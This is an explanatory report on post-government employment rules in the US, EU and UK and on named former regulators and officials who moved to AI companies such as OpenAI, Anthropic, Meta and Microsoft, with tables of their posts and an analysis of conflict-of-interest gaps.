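# Former US, EU and UK regulators in policy, legal and compliance jobs at AI companies

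## Who counts as a former regulator, and what limits their next job?

The revolving door is the movement of people between government and the industries it oversees. In artificial intelligence, the agencies involved are a handful in Washington, Brussels and London, and the companies are those that train the leading general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Mistral. A company that hires a former regulator gets someone who knows how the agency's staff interpret the law and which arguments they have rejected. Critics worry that an official who hopes for a job may go easy on the future employer, and that one who has taken the job may use confidential information or old friendships to help the company. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all restrict what departing officials may do next, but none has a general ban on joining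 a company one used to oversee.

### The agencies and their powers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law. It can sue a company that deceives users about a chatbot or mishandles their data, and it can challenge mergers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has less to do with AI models themselves. It licenses radio spectrum and satellites and regulates phone calls, including robocalls with AI-generated voices. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced chips, and its CHIPS Program Office distributes subsidies for making them.

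The European Commission enforces competition law and, through its AI Office, the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. McNeil (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, that the office was adding 38 people as enforcement began in August 2026. The Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation, fine the company or cut off its access to the EU market.

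Britain has no single AI regulator. The law firm Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* describes how existing bodies divide the work:

- The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers and partnerships. Since December 2023 it has opened five merger investigations into AI deals, including Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. In four it found that it lacked jurisdiction, and it cleared the fifth.
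- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law and is seeking assurances from model developers about the personal information in their training data.
- Ofcom, the communications regulator, applies the Online Safety Act to some chatbots. It has fined the operator of an AI "nudification" site and opened an investigation into the use of the Grok chatbot on X.

### Who is in and who is out

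From here on, "former regulator" means someone who worked at a body that makes rules for companies, enforces them or tests compliance with them, and who now holds a policy, legal, compliance or comparable senior job at an AI company. FTC and FCC commissioners count, even though a president appoints them, because they vote on cases. Officials who leave for a law firm or consultancy do not count, even if the firm has AI clients.

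Three people often named in the same press reports fall outside this rule. George Osborne, Britain's finance minister from 2010 to 2016, was an elected politician at the head of a ministry. Ann O'Leary was chief of staff to Gavin Newsom, the governor of California. Dean Ball comes closest to qualifying because he was a senior policy adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but that office advises the president and does not investigate companies or issue rules that bind them. He joined OpenAI in June 2026 to lead a team on frontier policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*. All three can offer an employer contacts and political judgment, but not an investigator's knowledge of a case file.

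### United States: a limit on contact, not on jobs

The main American rule is a criminal statute, section 207 of title 18 of the US Code. The US Office of Government Ethics notes in its summary, *18 U.S.C. § 207*, that none of the statute's restrictions stops anyone from accepting a job. They forbid certain activities on the new employer's behalf. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*, contains three that matter most for agency staff:

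- For life, a former official may not communicate with or appear before any federal agency or court, with intent to influence it, on a particular matter in which he or she took part "personally and substantially". A particular matter is a specific case, contract or investigation involving named parties.
- For two years, the same ban applies to particular matters that were pending under the person's official responsibility during the last year of service, even if subordinates did all the work.
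- For one year, a senior official may not contact his or her former agency to seek official action on any matter at all. Seniority depends mostly on pay: the threshold is 86.5 percent of the rate for level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top appointees.

Two gaps follow from this wording. The first two bans reach only matters with named parties, so they do not touch general policy. Someone who spent two years drafting an export rule for AI chips can lobby former colleagues about that rule on the first day of a new job, unless he or she was senior enough for the one-year ban. And all three bans concern contact with the government. A former official who stays out of sight may advise the new employer on anything, including the very case he or she worked on. (The statute has a narrow exception for trade and treaty negotiations, where it forbids aid and advice based on certain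 confidential information for a year.)

Presidents sometimes add further restrictions by executive order. Joe Biden required his political appointees to sign a pledge that extended the one-year ban to two years and barred the more senior appointees from "shadow lobbying", meaning materially helping others make contacts that the appointees themselves could not make. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

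Until recently the FTC had its own, stricter rule. Under the version in force in June 2026, which the eCFR's *Miscellaneous Rules* reproduces, former employees needed clearance before taking part in any FTC proceeding or investigation that had been pending while they worked there. For three years after leaving, they also needed clearance for any matter on which they had probably seen nonpublic information. Advising behind the scenes counted as taking part. The general counsel normally had ten business days to answer, and requests went on the public record. If the FTC barred someone because of personal work on a case, that person's partners and associates could act in it only after swearing that they had screened their colleague off. The FTC Office of Inspector General knew of no other federal agency that required such clearance, according to its *Management of Post-FTC Employment Matters*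 (2022).

The FTC abolished the rule on September 24, 2026. In *Rules of Practice* (2026), the agency argues that the rule duplicated other law, that it deterred economists and technologists from joining, and that a clearance could give a former employee a defense against prosecution under section 207. The recruitment argument is plausible, since most other agencies had no similar rule. The duplication argument is weaker. The FTC concedes that its new text, like section 207, does not cover behind-the-scenes help or knowledge of nonpublic information, and it relies on the bar associations' professional rules to fill the gap. Those rules generally forbid a lawyer to work for a private client on a matter he or she handled in government, but they do not bind the economists and technologists the FTC says it wants to recruit.

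Prosecutors also seldom use the criminal law that remains, section 207. Between 2016 and late 2022, the FTC Office of Inspector General investigated two alleged violations and substantiated one, which the Justice Department declined to prosecute.

### European Union: consent, mostly out of view

The European Commission reviews former officials' new jobs under Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations, the employment law for EU officials. Anyone who plans to take up work within two years of leaving must inform the institution first. The institution may forbid the work or attach conditions if it relates to what the official did in the last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests. If the institution doesn't respond within 30 working days, it is taken to have consented. It must also, "in principle", bar former senior officials for 12 months from lobbying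 its staff on matters those officials were responsible for.

Commissioners, the politicians who head the European Commission, are covered by a separate code of conduct. For two years after leaving office, or three for a former president, they must give notice of new jobs and may not lobby the Commission on matters from their old portfolio. If a new job relates to that portfolio, an independent ethical committee gives an opinion.

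On paper these powers are broader than anything in American law, but it is harder to see how the Commission uses them. In May 2024 the US law firm Paul Weiss announced that it had hired a director from the Commission's competition department for its new Brussels office, and praised his "unparalleled insight". Nine days later Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints of maladministration in EU institutions, wrote to the Commission's president. Her letter, in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission handles revolving door moves by senior staff members*, records that the Commission had not forbidden the move and would not disclose details about it, citing data protection, even though the firm had published the man's full professional history.

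O'Reilly asked the Commission to publish the restrictions at once. In an earlier, wider inquiry, she had asked for former staff to have their new employers publish any restrictions, but the Commission replied that it could not require this. She had also urged it to forbid moves temporarily where it could not enforce the conditions. Her objection is that competitors and journalists who do not know a former director must stay away from a given merger cannot notice if he gets involved in it. The Commission publishes a yearly list of the senior officials' cases it has assessed, but the list appears too long after a move to be of much use for checking conduct in the first months.

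### United Kingdom: wide rules with no penalty

The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* cover British civil servants. Officials at director general level and above must apply for approval of every job they want to take within two years of leaving, and they are normally banned from lobbying the government for two years. Permanent secretaries, who run departments, must also wait at least three months. The Rules cover the next two grades down for two years and everyone else normally for one, but these officials need to apply only if they meet one of several criteria. These include having been responsible for regulatory decisions affecting the new employer, or having had any official dealings with it, in their last two years of service. Applicants may not accept or announce a job before the decision. The department can approve the job outright, bar particular work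 or impose a waiting period, and all conditions end two years after departure.

The accompanying guidance, the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants - Guidance*, is stricter than the American or European texts. By default, former officials should not work in a sector they were responsible for regulating, and they and their departments must show why an exception would be harmless. The guidance also discourages "in-house" lobbying jobs, which is directly relevant to corporate policy teams. Applicants have a stronger case for an exception if they are returning to a former profession.

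Until it closed on October 13, 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (Acoba) advised on the most senior cases. For example, its letter set two-year conditions on Liam Booth-Smith, a former Downing Street chief of staff, when he joined Anthropic (Acoba's *Business Appointment Application* (2025)). Former ministers now apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, and civil servants to the Civil Service Commission (Acoba, 2025). The change affects few people because departments decide the vast majority of civil servants' applications themselves (Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025)).

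Whether the Rules cover a regulator's staff depends on its legal form. The CMA is a government department without a minister, and its employees are civil servants, so the Rules cover them. When Andrea Coscelli, the CMA's former chief executive, wanted to advise the consultancy Keystone Strategy, Acoba's *Advice letter Dr Andrea Coscelli consultant Keystone Strategy LLP* recommended conditions and a waiting period. Ofcom and the ICO are separate public bodies whose staff are not civil servants, so the Rules do not apply to them directly. Ofcom's *Colleague Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2026) requires most staff to tell Ofcom once they have agreed to join a company it regulates, and group directors to do so as soon as they apply. These duties apply to current staff, and the policy's section on job offers sets no waiting period after they leave, though an individual contract might.

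The British system's weak point is enforcement. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, found that the Rules lack meaningful sanctions (Allott, 2026, *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*). It recommended that the government explore penalties, including for employers, and publish a register of serious breaches. It also warned that a punitive system could deter talented people from public service. A month earlier, the Civil Service Commission had opened a consultation on changing the Rules (Markson, 2026, *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules*).

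### One investigator under three systems

Suppose a mid-ranking investigator spends her last year in government on an inquiry into an AI company. Three months after she resigns, while the inquiry is still open, the company offers her a job on its legal and policy team.

If she worked at the FTC, she can start at once without permission. She may never contact the FTC, another federal agency or a court to influence that inquiry for the company. She may call her old colleagues about an unrelated merger, unless it was pending under her responsibility in her final year. Section 207 does not stop her from explaining to the company how the investigators think or helping to draft replies to their questions. Bar rules should stop her from doing that if she is a lawyer, but they do not apply if she is a data scientist. Before September 2026, the clearance rule would have kept her off the case in either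 role. If she had been a senior official, she also could not approach the FTC on any company business for another nine months.

If she worked at the AI Office, she must notify the Commission before she starts. The inquiry falls within her last three years of service, so the Commission can forbid the job for the remaining 21 months of the two-year period. It can also approve the job on condition that she stays out of the inquiry, including behind the scenes. If the Commission doesn't answer within 30 working days, she may take the job without conditions. Because she was not senior, her case would not appear in the yearly list.

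If the hypothetical investigator worked at the CMA, she has to apply before accepting the job, and the CMA itself decides. The guidance suggests it would refuse, or at least impose a long wait. The CMA has been milder in less extreme cases. One director, Adam Cooper, left on November 19, 2024 and joined the consultancy Fingleton Associates the next day. He mainly had to stay off any matter he had been involved in, and the CMA's *Business Appointment Rules advice, October to December 2024* (2025) lists Microsoft/OpenAI among those matters. Another director started at the delivery company Deliveroo less than four weeks after leaving, also with conditions, according to the CMA's *Business Appointment Rules advice, October to December 2025*. But a consultancy is not the target of an open inquiry, and the investigator would have a much harder case to make. If she took the job without approval,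 she would risk little more than bad press.

If she had worked at Ofcom, she would not need approval to take the job. She would not have to report the offer either, because it came after she left. She would still commit an offense if she passed on, without consent, information about another business that Ofcom had obtained using its legal powers.

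## Which former FTC, FCC and Commerce Department officials work at AI companies?

The table lists nine people who worked for the FTC, the FCC or the Commerce Department and later took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Microsoft.

| Name | Public post | Job in between | Company post | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Rossen | FTC, senior attorney in the Bureau of Consumer Protection; dates unconfirmed | Law firm; dates unconfirmed | OpenAI, associate general counsel and head of policy legal; start date unconfirmed | Legal, policy |
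| Melinda Claybaugh | FTC, 12 years; dates unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Meta, privacy policy director; in post in September 2024 | Policy |
| Julie Brill | FTC commissioner, 2010–2016 | Law firm, 2016–2017 | Microsoft, from 2017, latterly chief privacy officer; at the law firm Manatt since 2026 | Compliance, policy |
| Kevin Martin | FCC commissioner, 2001–2005; chairman, 2005–2009 | Think tank, then law firm | Facebook (now Meta), from 2015; vice president of global public policy from January 2025 | Policy, lobbying |
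| Aaron Chatterji | Commerce Department chief economist, 2021–2022; White House CHIPS coordinator, 2022–2023 | Duke University | OpenAI, chief economist, from October 2024 | Research |
| Benjamin Schwartz | CHIPS Program Office, head of the National Security Division; dates unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | OpenAI, by August 2026; title unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Morgan Dwyer | CHIPS Program Office, investment portfolio; dates unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | OpenAI, by August 2026; title unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
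| Elizabeth Kelly | US AI Safety Institute, director, February 2024–February 2025 | Unconfirmed | Anthropic, head of beneficial deployments, by December 2025 | Work with nonprofits |
| Paul Christiano | US AI Safety Institute, head of AI safety, from April 2024; CAISI adviser as of September 2026 | None: the posts overlapped | OpenAI Foundation, board member, from September 2026 | Oversight |

Three of the nine only loosely count as former regulators at AI companies. Brill no longer works at an AI company. Chatterji gave economic advice and did not write or enforce rules. Christiano was still advising CAISI when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, so he was not yet a former official.

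### FTC lawyers in legal and privacy jobs

Ben Rossen's job at OpenAI is close to the kind that critics of the revolving door object to. According to *Ben Rossen, CIPP/US*, a profile from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he leads the company's legal analysis of new AI laws around the world. That analysis guides OpenAI's strategy on copyright, international standards and the regulation of the most capable models. He also advises on internal procedures for releasing models responsibly.

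He was a senior attorney and adviser in the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection. He also worked for the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles consumer protection and privacy bills. He therefore knows how an agency builds a case and how Congress drafts the law behind it. Little of his work at OpenAI requires contact with the FTC, so the bans in section 207 would barely affect it even if he had come straight from the agency. The profile is undated and lists no event after 2025, so it doesn't show whether he still holds the post in late 2026.

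Melinda Claybaugh spent 12 years at the FTC before leading privacy policy at Meta. Her FTC background is valuable to the company, whose 2019 settlement with the agency cost it $5 billion and set detailed requirements for its privacy program. Her work extends to AI because Meta trains its models partly on users' posts. In September 2024 she confirmed to an Australian Senate inquiry that the company had used public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram going back to 2007. That testimony provides the firmest date for her time at Meta; her start date and current status are unconfirmed.

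Julie Brill was an FTC commissioner, a more senior post than either of them held. She voted on cases, including some on privacy, financial fraud and competition in high-tech markets. She left in 2016, spent about a year at the law firm Hogan Lovells and joined Microsoft in 2017. Her last title there was chief privacy officer and corporate vice president for global privacy, safety and regulatory affairs.

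Brill oversaw Microsoft's regulatory strategy on AI, digital safety and lawful access (government demands for user data), according to Manatt, the law firm that hired her in 2026. She also led the company's global advocacy on privacy and AI and advised large customers on compliance. She is a national advisor at Manatt in Boston, where she may well still advise AI companies, but as an outside consultant.

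### An FCC chairman who arrived before the AI boom

Kevin Martin took much longer to join a technology company. He left the FCC in 2009 for the Aspen Institute, a think tank, and later led the telecommunications practice at the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. In May 2015 Facebook named him vice president for mobile and global access policy. Huddleston (2015) reported in *Facebook hires former FCC chair to add regulatory muscle* that Martin had already advised the company for two years on wireless spectrum and mobile internet.

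Facebook hired the former FCC chairman for work unrelated to AI. It was trying to bring internet access to developing countries with satellites and drones, through a project called Internet.org. In India, supporters of net neutrality had objected that the free service reached only a handful of content providers. The former chairman had dealt with both spectrum and net neutrality in the US.

In January 2025 Meta promoted Martin to vice president of global public policy under Joel Kaplan, the company's most prominent Republican. Semafor's *Meta will appoint Republican Joel Kaplan to lead global policy team* (2025) presented the promotion as part of a policy operation well placed for a Republican-dominated Washington. Martin had left the FCC sixteen years earlier, and his standing in the party probably mattered more to Meta than his knowledge of FCC procedure. Semafor grouped him with Kaplan,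 a former White House deputy chief of staff, and Jennifer Newstead, Meta's general counsel and formerly the State Department's top lawyer. Neither Kaplan nor Newstead had been a regulator. Whether Martin still has the job in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI has hired anyone directly from the FCC. xAI would have the most obvious use for a former FCC official, because it now belongs to SpaceX, which needs FCC licenses for its satellites.

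### Commerce officials who worked on chip subsidies

The CHIPS Program Office gives companies subsidies and sets rules for those that accept them, such as limits on expanding chip production in China. Two of its former managers went to OpenAI, according to the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). Morgan Dwyer led work to build a $39 billion investment portfolio and sat on the committee that oversaw investments. Benjamin Schwartz led the office's National Security Division.

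The Revolving Door Project is a watchdog group that campaigns against bringing people like Dwyer and Schwartz back into senior government jobs, so it has an interest in making their moves look bad, but less reason to misstate the jobs they took. The group's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) describes checking work histories against professional biographies and government records, but it gives no OpenAI titles or start dates for either person. Both would be useful for planning data centers and securing the chips OpenAI needs in huge quantities, but they could equally be working on government relations.

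Neither Dwyer nor Schwartz had much chance to go easy on a future employer, because they did not oversee OpenAI and the office's large awards went to chipmakers such as Intel, TSMC and Micron. The more realistic concern is what they learned about other firms. Applicants for subsidies had to give the office confidential financial plans, and some of those applicants make or package the chips that AI companies depend on. Federal law forbids officials to disclose such secrets, even after they leave, but they may still remember which projects looked weak.

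Aaron Chatterji was the Commerce Department's chief economist before he worked on the same subsidies at the White House. There he coordinated the implementation of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that created the program. He then returned to Duke University, where he was a business professor, and in October 2024 OpenAI announced him as its first chief economist.

There, he researches how AI affects the economy. For example, he co-wrote *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), which analyzed a large sample of messages and found that most had nothing to do with work. Such findings can help a company in arguments about jobs and regulation, and an economist who has served in government lends them credibility. But this research does not involve asking an agency for a favorable decision. His status in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

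### The first head of the government's AI testers

Elizabeth Kelly went to work for a company whose models her own institute had arranged to test. She had helped to shape the Biden administration's domestic AI policy at the White House, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*, before she became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024. There she was responsible for managing the institute and coordinating with AI programs across the government, as NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* sets out. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of the Commerce Department that houses the institute.)

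Under Kelly, the US AI Safety Institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind between the US government and industry. Kelly left on February 5, 2025, just over two weeks after Donald Trump took office. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that his plans for the institute were unclear at the time.

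Kelly was head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic by December 2, 2025, when *Fortune* published her article *At Anthropic, we believe that AI can increase nonprofit capacity* (Kelly, 2025), about the company's work with more than 100 organizations. Her exact starting date is not well documented, but she started less than ten months after leaving her previous job.

Of the nine, Kelly comes closest to the classic revolving-door case, since she oversaw an agreement with Anthropic and then joined the company. The lifetime ban in section 207 probably prevents her from contacting the government on Anthropic's behalf about that agreement, but not from telling her new colleagues how the government's testers work.

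There are also good reasons not to assume anything improper. The institute could not fine a company or block a release, so she had no penalties to waive. OpenAI signed the same kind of agreement at the same time. The change of president gave her an ordinary reason to leave. Helping nonprofits use AI is also very different from lobbying the Commerce Department.

### Did Christiano leave the government?

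Paul Christiano moved from the AI industry to the government and back. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and helped develop the now standard method of training models on human ratings of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In April 2024 NIST announced him as the AI Safety Institute's head of AI safety, on a leadership team under Kelly. His duties were to design and run tests of leading models, especially for capabilities that could threaten national security, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano*.

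News reports disagreed about his government role when OpenAI announced his appointment on September 9, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his CAISI role in the past tense and reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that he had left CAISI but was still an adviser at a government safety office in the Commerce Department. It is unclear how both could be true, because CAISI is the department's office for testing AI.

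In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation wrote that he "is a Senior Tech Advisor" at CAISI, and added in a footnote that he will recuse himself there from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. According to the same announcement, he joined only the Foundation's board and is a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

Christiano still had a government role in September 2026, although not the one he started with. MATS's *Paul Christiano*, an undated profile from a research training program, lists him as both a CAISI adviser and executive director of the Alignment Research Center, which suggests the advisory job was part-time. It is less clear whether he still had it in November. The introduction to Patel's interview with him that month, *Paul Christiano* (2026), mentioned the Alignment Research Center and the OpenAI board and described his government work as past. But a podcast introduction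 is weak evidence that he resigned, and this one also overstated his old rank by calling him the former head of the whole institute, which was Kelly's job.

Because he holds both posts at once, the relevant law is section 208 of title 18 rather than the post-employment rules. This criminal statute bars serving officials from taking part in certain matters that affect the finances of an organization on whose board they sit, so his recusal is partly a legal necessity. The recusal is also broad, since it removes the work the institute originally hired him to do. But he can still advise on general standards, and a standard for testing AI models would affect OpenAI along with everyone else. The recusal is vague about whether such a standard counts as an "OpenAI-related" matter.

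Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model under an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he estimated that risk at 4 percent over the next year.

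By November, while on OpenAI's board but speaking as a private citizen, he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10 percent. He also said that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

Some readers of Christiano's post were unconvinced. One replied that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave with little integrity. Another thought he had already given up much of his public voice when he joined the government, so he lost little by taking the new job. When asked, Christiano confirmed he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement in 2021. A commenter described it as a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or interfere with its business relationships, but Christiano disputes that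 reading. He said he owned no OpenAI equity when he joined NIST and owns none now.

The exchange exposed a conflict of interest that rules about leaving government do not cover. Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, joined the institute with an old agreement with the company, whose models he would help test. He had also belonged to Anthropic's oversight body, which he left when he joined the government, according to Financial News.

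### How long they waited, and what they do now

Kelly joined an AI company within ten months, and Christiano did so without leaving government first. Brill and Chatterji each spent about a year elsewhere, while Martin waited six years. The delay matters because knowledge of open cases becomes outdated and the shorter bans in section 207 expire. By the time Facebook hired Martin, only the lifetime ban was likely to remain.

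A former official at a law firm may already be advising a future employer. Martin began advising Facebook in about 2013, two years before he joined its staff, so his job title alone would date the move too late. Law firms rarely publish full client lists, so outsiders usually cannot tell when such a relationship began.

The nine also do very different work. Claybaugh, Brill and Martin took jobs that involve presenting a company's policy positions to governments, and Rossen supplies legal analysis for them. Chatterji does research, Kelly runs a program for nonprofits and Christiano oversees safety. The limits in section 207 matter most for jobs like Martin's, but Kelly and Christiano know far more than he does about how the government tests AI models, and their knowledge is recent. A search limited to registered lobbyists could easily miss both.

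## Which former European Commission and UK officials work at AI companies?

Nicholas Banasevic, who investigated technology companies for the European Commission and now works for Microsoft, is the clearest European case of a regulator joining an AI company. The best-documented British cases involve advisers, policy officials and politicians, several of whom joined Anthropic.

| Name | Public post | Job in between | Company post | Former regulator? |
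|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Banasevic | European Commission competition department, over 20 years; left January 2022 | Law firm, 2022–2024 | Microsoft, head of competition and regulation for Europe, from July 2024 | Yes |
| Aura Salla | European Commission, policy adviser; left February 2020 | None | Facebook (now Meta), head of EU affairs, from 2020; later a member of the European Parliament, dates unconfirmed | Loosely |
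| Daisy McGregor | UK science ministry, deputy director for international AI policy; left February 2025 | None | Anthropic, external affairs, from March 2025 | No, policy official |
| James Lowe | UK science ministry, head of AI engineering; left December 2025 | None | Anthropic, technical staff, from December 2025 | No, engineer |
| Liam Booth-Smith | Downing Street chief of staff; left mid-2024 | Unconfirmed | Anthropic, external affairs, from 2025 | No, political adviser |
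| Matt Clifford | Prime minister's AI adviser until 2025; chair of the research agency ARIA from 2022 | None: the posts overlapped | Anthropic, managing director of international affairs, from September 2026 | No, adviser and research funder |

### From the competition department to Microsoft

Nicholas Banasevic spent more than 20 years in the Commission's competition department, DG COMP. By the end he was an acting director and ran the unit for antitrust cases in the high-tech sector, according to *Former European Commission DG Competition Head of Unit Nicholas Banasevic Joins Gibson* (2022), an announcement by Gibson Dunn, the law firm that hired him. MLex's *Microsoft hires ex-EU enforcer Banasevic amid increased scrutiny of tech, AI* noted that he had played a prominent role in investigating Google, Intel and Microsoft, his current employer. He leads Microsoft's competition policy and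 its dealings with regulators across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to The Capitol Forum's speaker profile, *Nick Banasevic*.

His two and a half years at the law firm made a legal difference. Officials must notify the Commission of new jobs for only two years after they leave, and that period ended six months before he joined Microsoft. Armangau (2025), in *From Brussels to Microsoft*, reported that the Commission had approved the Microsoft job. In fact it had approved the earlier move to the law firm, as the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission responded to concerns* (2025) makes clear. (The decision omits the names of the official and the company, but the dates and posts match his.)

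Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued that his inside knowledge would help Microsoft and disadvantage the Commission. In October 2024, LobbyControl (2024) made this argument to Margrethe Vestager, then competition commissioner. The Commission replied that it had no evidence of a breach. In February 2025, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry, and her staff inspected the Commission's confidential files.

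The inquiry gives a rare view of how the Commission handles such a move. In July 2021 Banasevic declared a possible conflict of interest over the law firm, and DG COMP took him off cases involving it or clients under investigation. In October the Commission approved the job with conditions. The most important one permanently bars him from working, even indirectly, on any case he was responsible for at DG COMP or on any related case. The Commission gave him a list of those cases and updated it after he left. This ban goes further than the American lifetime ban, which does not cover behind-the-scenes advice.

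In November 2024, a month after LobbyControl's letter, he asked whether he could work for Microsoft on a competition case that was not on the list. The Commission told him in December that any involvement, direct or indirect, would risk a conflict of interest. The Ombudsman called this approach robust and closed the inquiry in November 2025, finding no maladministration.

The Commission's answer is good evidence that the restriction has some effect, but the Commission considered that case only because he asked about it. Microsoft's competitors cannot see the list, so Emily O'Reilly's earlier objection to unpublished restrictions applies here too. He is also allowed to explain to Microsoft how DG COMP builds a case, provided he reveals nothing confidential and does not work on the cases covered by the ban.

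Two other senior competition officials, Cecilio Madero Villarejo (a former head of antitrust) and Carles Esteva Mosso, also left for law firms that act for big technology companies, according to Competition Policy International's *Top Big Tech Investigator Quits European Commission*. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Mistral has hired a senior official directly from the Commission's competition or digital department.

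### An earlier move to Facebook

Aura Salla left the Commission in February 2020 and announced less than three months later that she would run Facebook's EU lobbying. She had worked there for over five years, first in the private office of Vice-President Jyrki Katainen and finally as an adviser on subjects including cybersecurity, disinformation and election interference. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *From Facebook friends to lobby consultants* (2020), she notified the Commission on March 31 and announced the job on May 6, a week before the Commission decided. Senior officials congratulated her anyway, including some from DG CNECT, the department responsible for regulating social media platforms.

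The Commission approved the job on May 13. It barred her from professional contact with her old advisory unit for six months and from lobbying the Commission for a year on anything she had worked on in her last three years there. It also told her not to exploit confidential insights. Corporate Europe Observatory objects that she could still tell Facebook whom to lobby, how and when, and that nobody could enforce the confidentiality condition. Both criticisms are fair, but they are about the conditions, not her conduct. Facebook said she was strictly complying with the conditions.

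Salla is only loosely a former regulator, because she advised on policy and did not investigate companies. She has since returned to the public sector as a member of the European Parliament. One of her colleagues, among the seven Facebook lobbyists who held European Parliament passes in 2020, had a closer connection to regulation, having come from DG CNECT. Corporate Europe Observatory did not name that person.

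### No confirmed move from the AI Office

As of December 2026, searches of the web, recent news and MLex, a regulatory news service, had found no confirmed case of anyone leaving the AI Office for an AI company.

That is only weak evidence that nobody has gone. Journalists seldom report on the careers of mid-ranking officials, and the European Commission's yearly reports cover only senior ones. The latest report came out on November 18, 2026, according to the Commission's *Staff and ethics* page. At least one person left the office in late 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that a recent departure would lead to further changes in the office's leadership. It is unclear where that person went.

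The office is also new. It opened in June 2024, had no head of AI safety until December 2025, and began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models only in August 2026, so its staff have had little time to gain enforcement experience that a company would pay for.

### British regulators mostly go elsewhere

It is also unclear whether any former employee of the CMA, Ofcom or the ICO now has a policy or legal job at an AI company. The CMA is the easiest to check because it publishes its decisions on senior leavers. The CMA (2026) listed the moves of five senior leavers for the last quarter of 2025, and none joined an AI company. The best known of them, chief economic adviser Mike Walker, went to the consultancy Frontier Economics. For six months he could not contact the CMA on behalf of the firm or its clients without the CMA's consent.

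Other senior CMA staff have also joined consultancies and law firms. Jessica Radke, its former deputy general counsel, started at the law firm Linklaters in May 2025, four days after leaving the CMA (CMA, 2025). Stefan Hunt, whose expertise was closer to AI, was chief data and technology insight officer, one of the CMA's most technical posts, until January 2023. He joined the consultancy Keystone Strategy the day after he left (CMA, 2023). Andrea Coscelli, the CMA's former chief executive, also wanted to advise Keystone. An AI company that wants to know how the CMA thinks may therefore find it simpler to hire a consultancy than to recruit a former official.

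The Business Appointment Rules do not apply directly to Ofcom and the ICO, so the rules do not require either body to publish decisions of this kind. In its reply to a freedom of information request, Ofcom disclosed that four director-level staff who have left since 2021 joined companies it regulates, but it did not name them or their employers (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

### AI policy officials who joined Anthropic

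The ministry that ran AI policy is easier to follow. Until the government abolished it in 2026, this was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and it too published decisions on senior leavers. Two of those on its 2025 list went to Anthropic, according to DSIT:

- Daisy McGregor, deputy director for international AI policy, left on February 28, 2025 and joined Anthropic's external affairs team in London on March 18.
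- James Lowe, head of AI engineering, left on December 1, 2025 and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day.

Imran Shafi, a director responsible for AI policy, left in June 2025 for Nscale, a British data center company. Nscale does not train leading models, but it signed a $45 billion computing deal with Anthropic in August 2026. DSIT (2026) listed the moves of four senior officials for the first quarter of 2026, and none of them joined an AI company.

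McGregor's case matters most for policy. The ministry barred McGregor from any dealings with the government for three months, and from lobbying it for a year for contracts or for policies that would benefit "Anthropic in particular". That wording leaves a gap like the one in American law, because a policy that helps every AI developer does not benefit Anthropic in particular.

The ministry also made generous exceptions. On February 14, 2025, two weeks before McGregor left, it had signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on using AI in public services. McGregor's conditions allowed work on any aspect of the memorandum, and on any other subject where the interests of the government and Anthropic were "aligned". The conditions did not specify who would decide whether those interests were aligned. It is unclear whether McGregor had worked on the memorandum in government.

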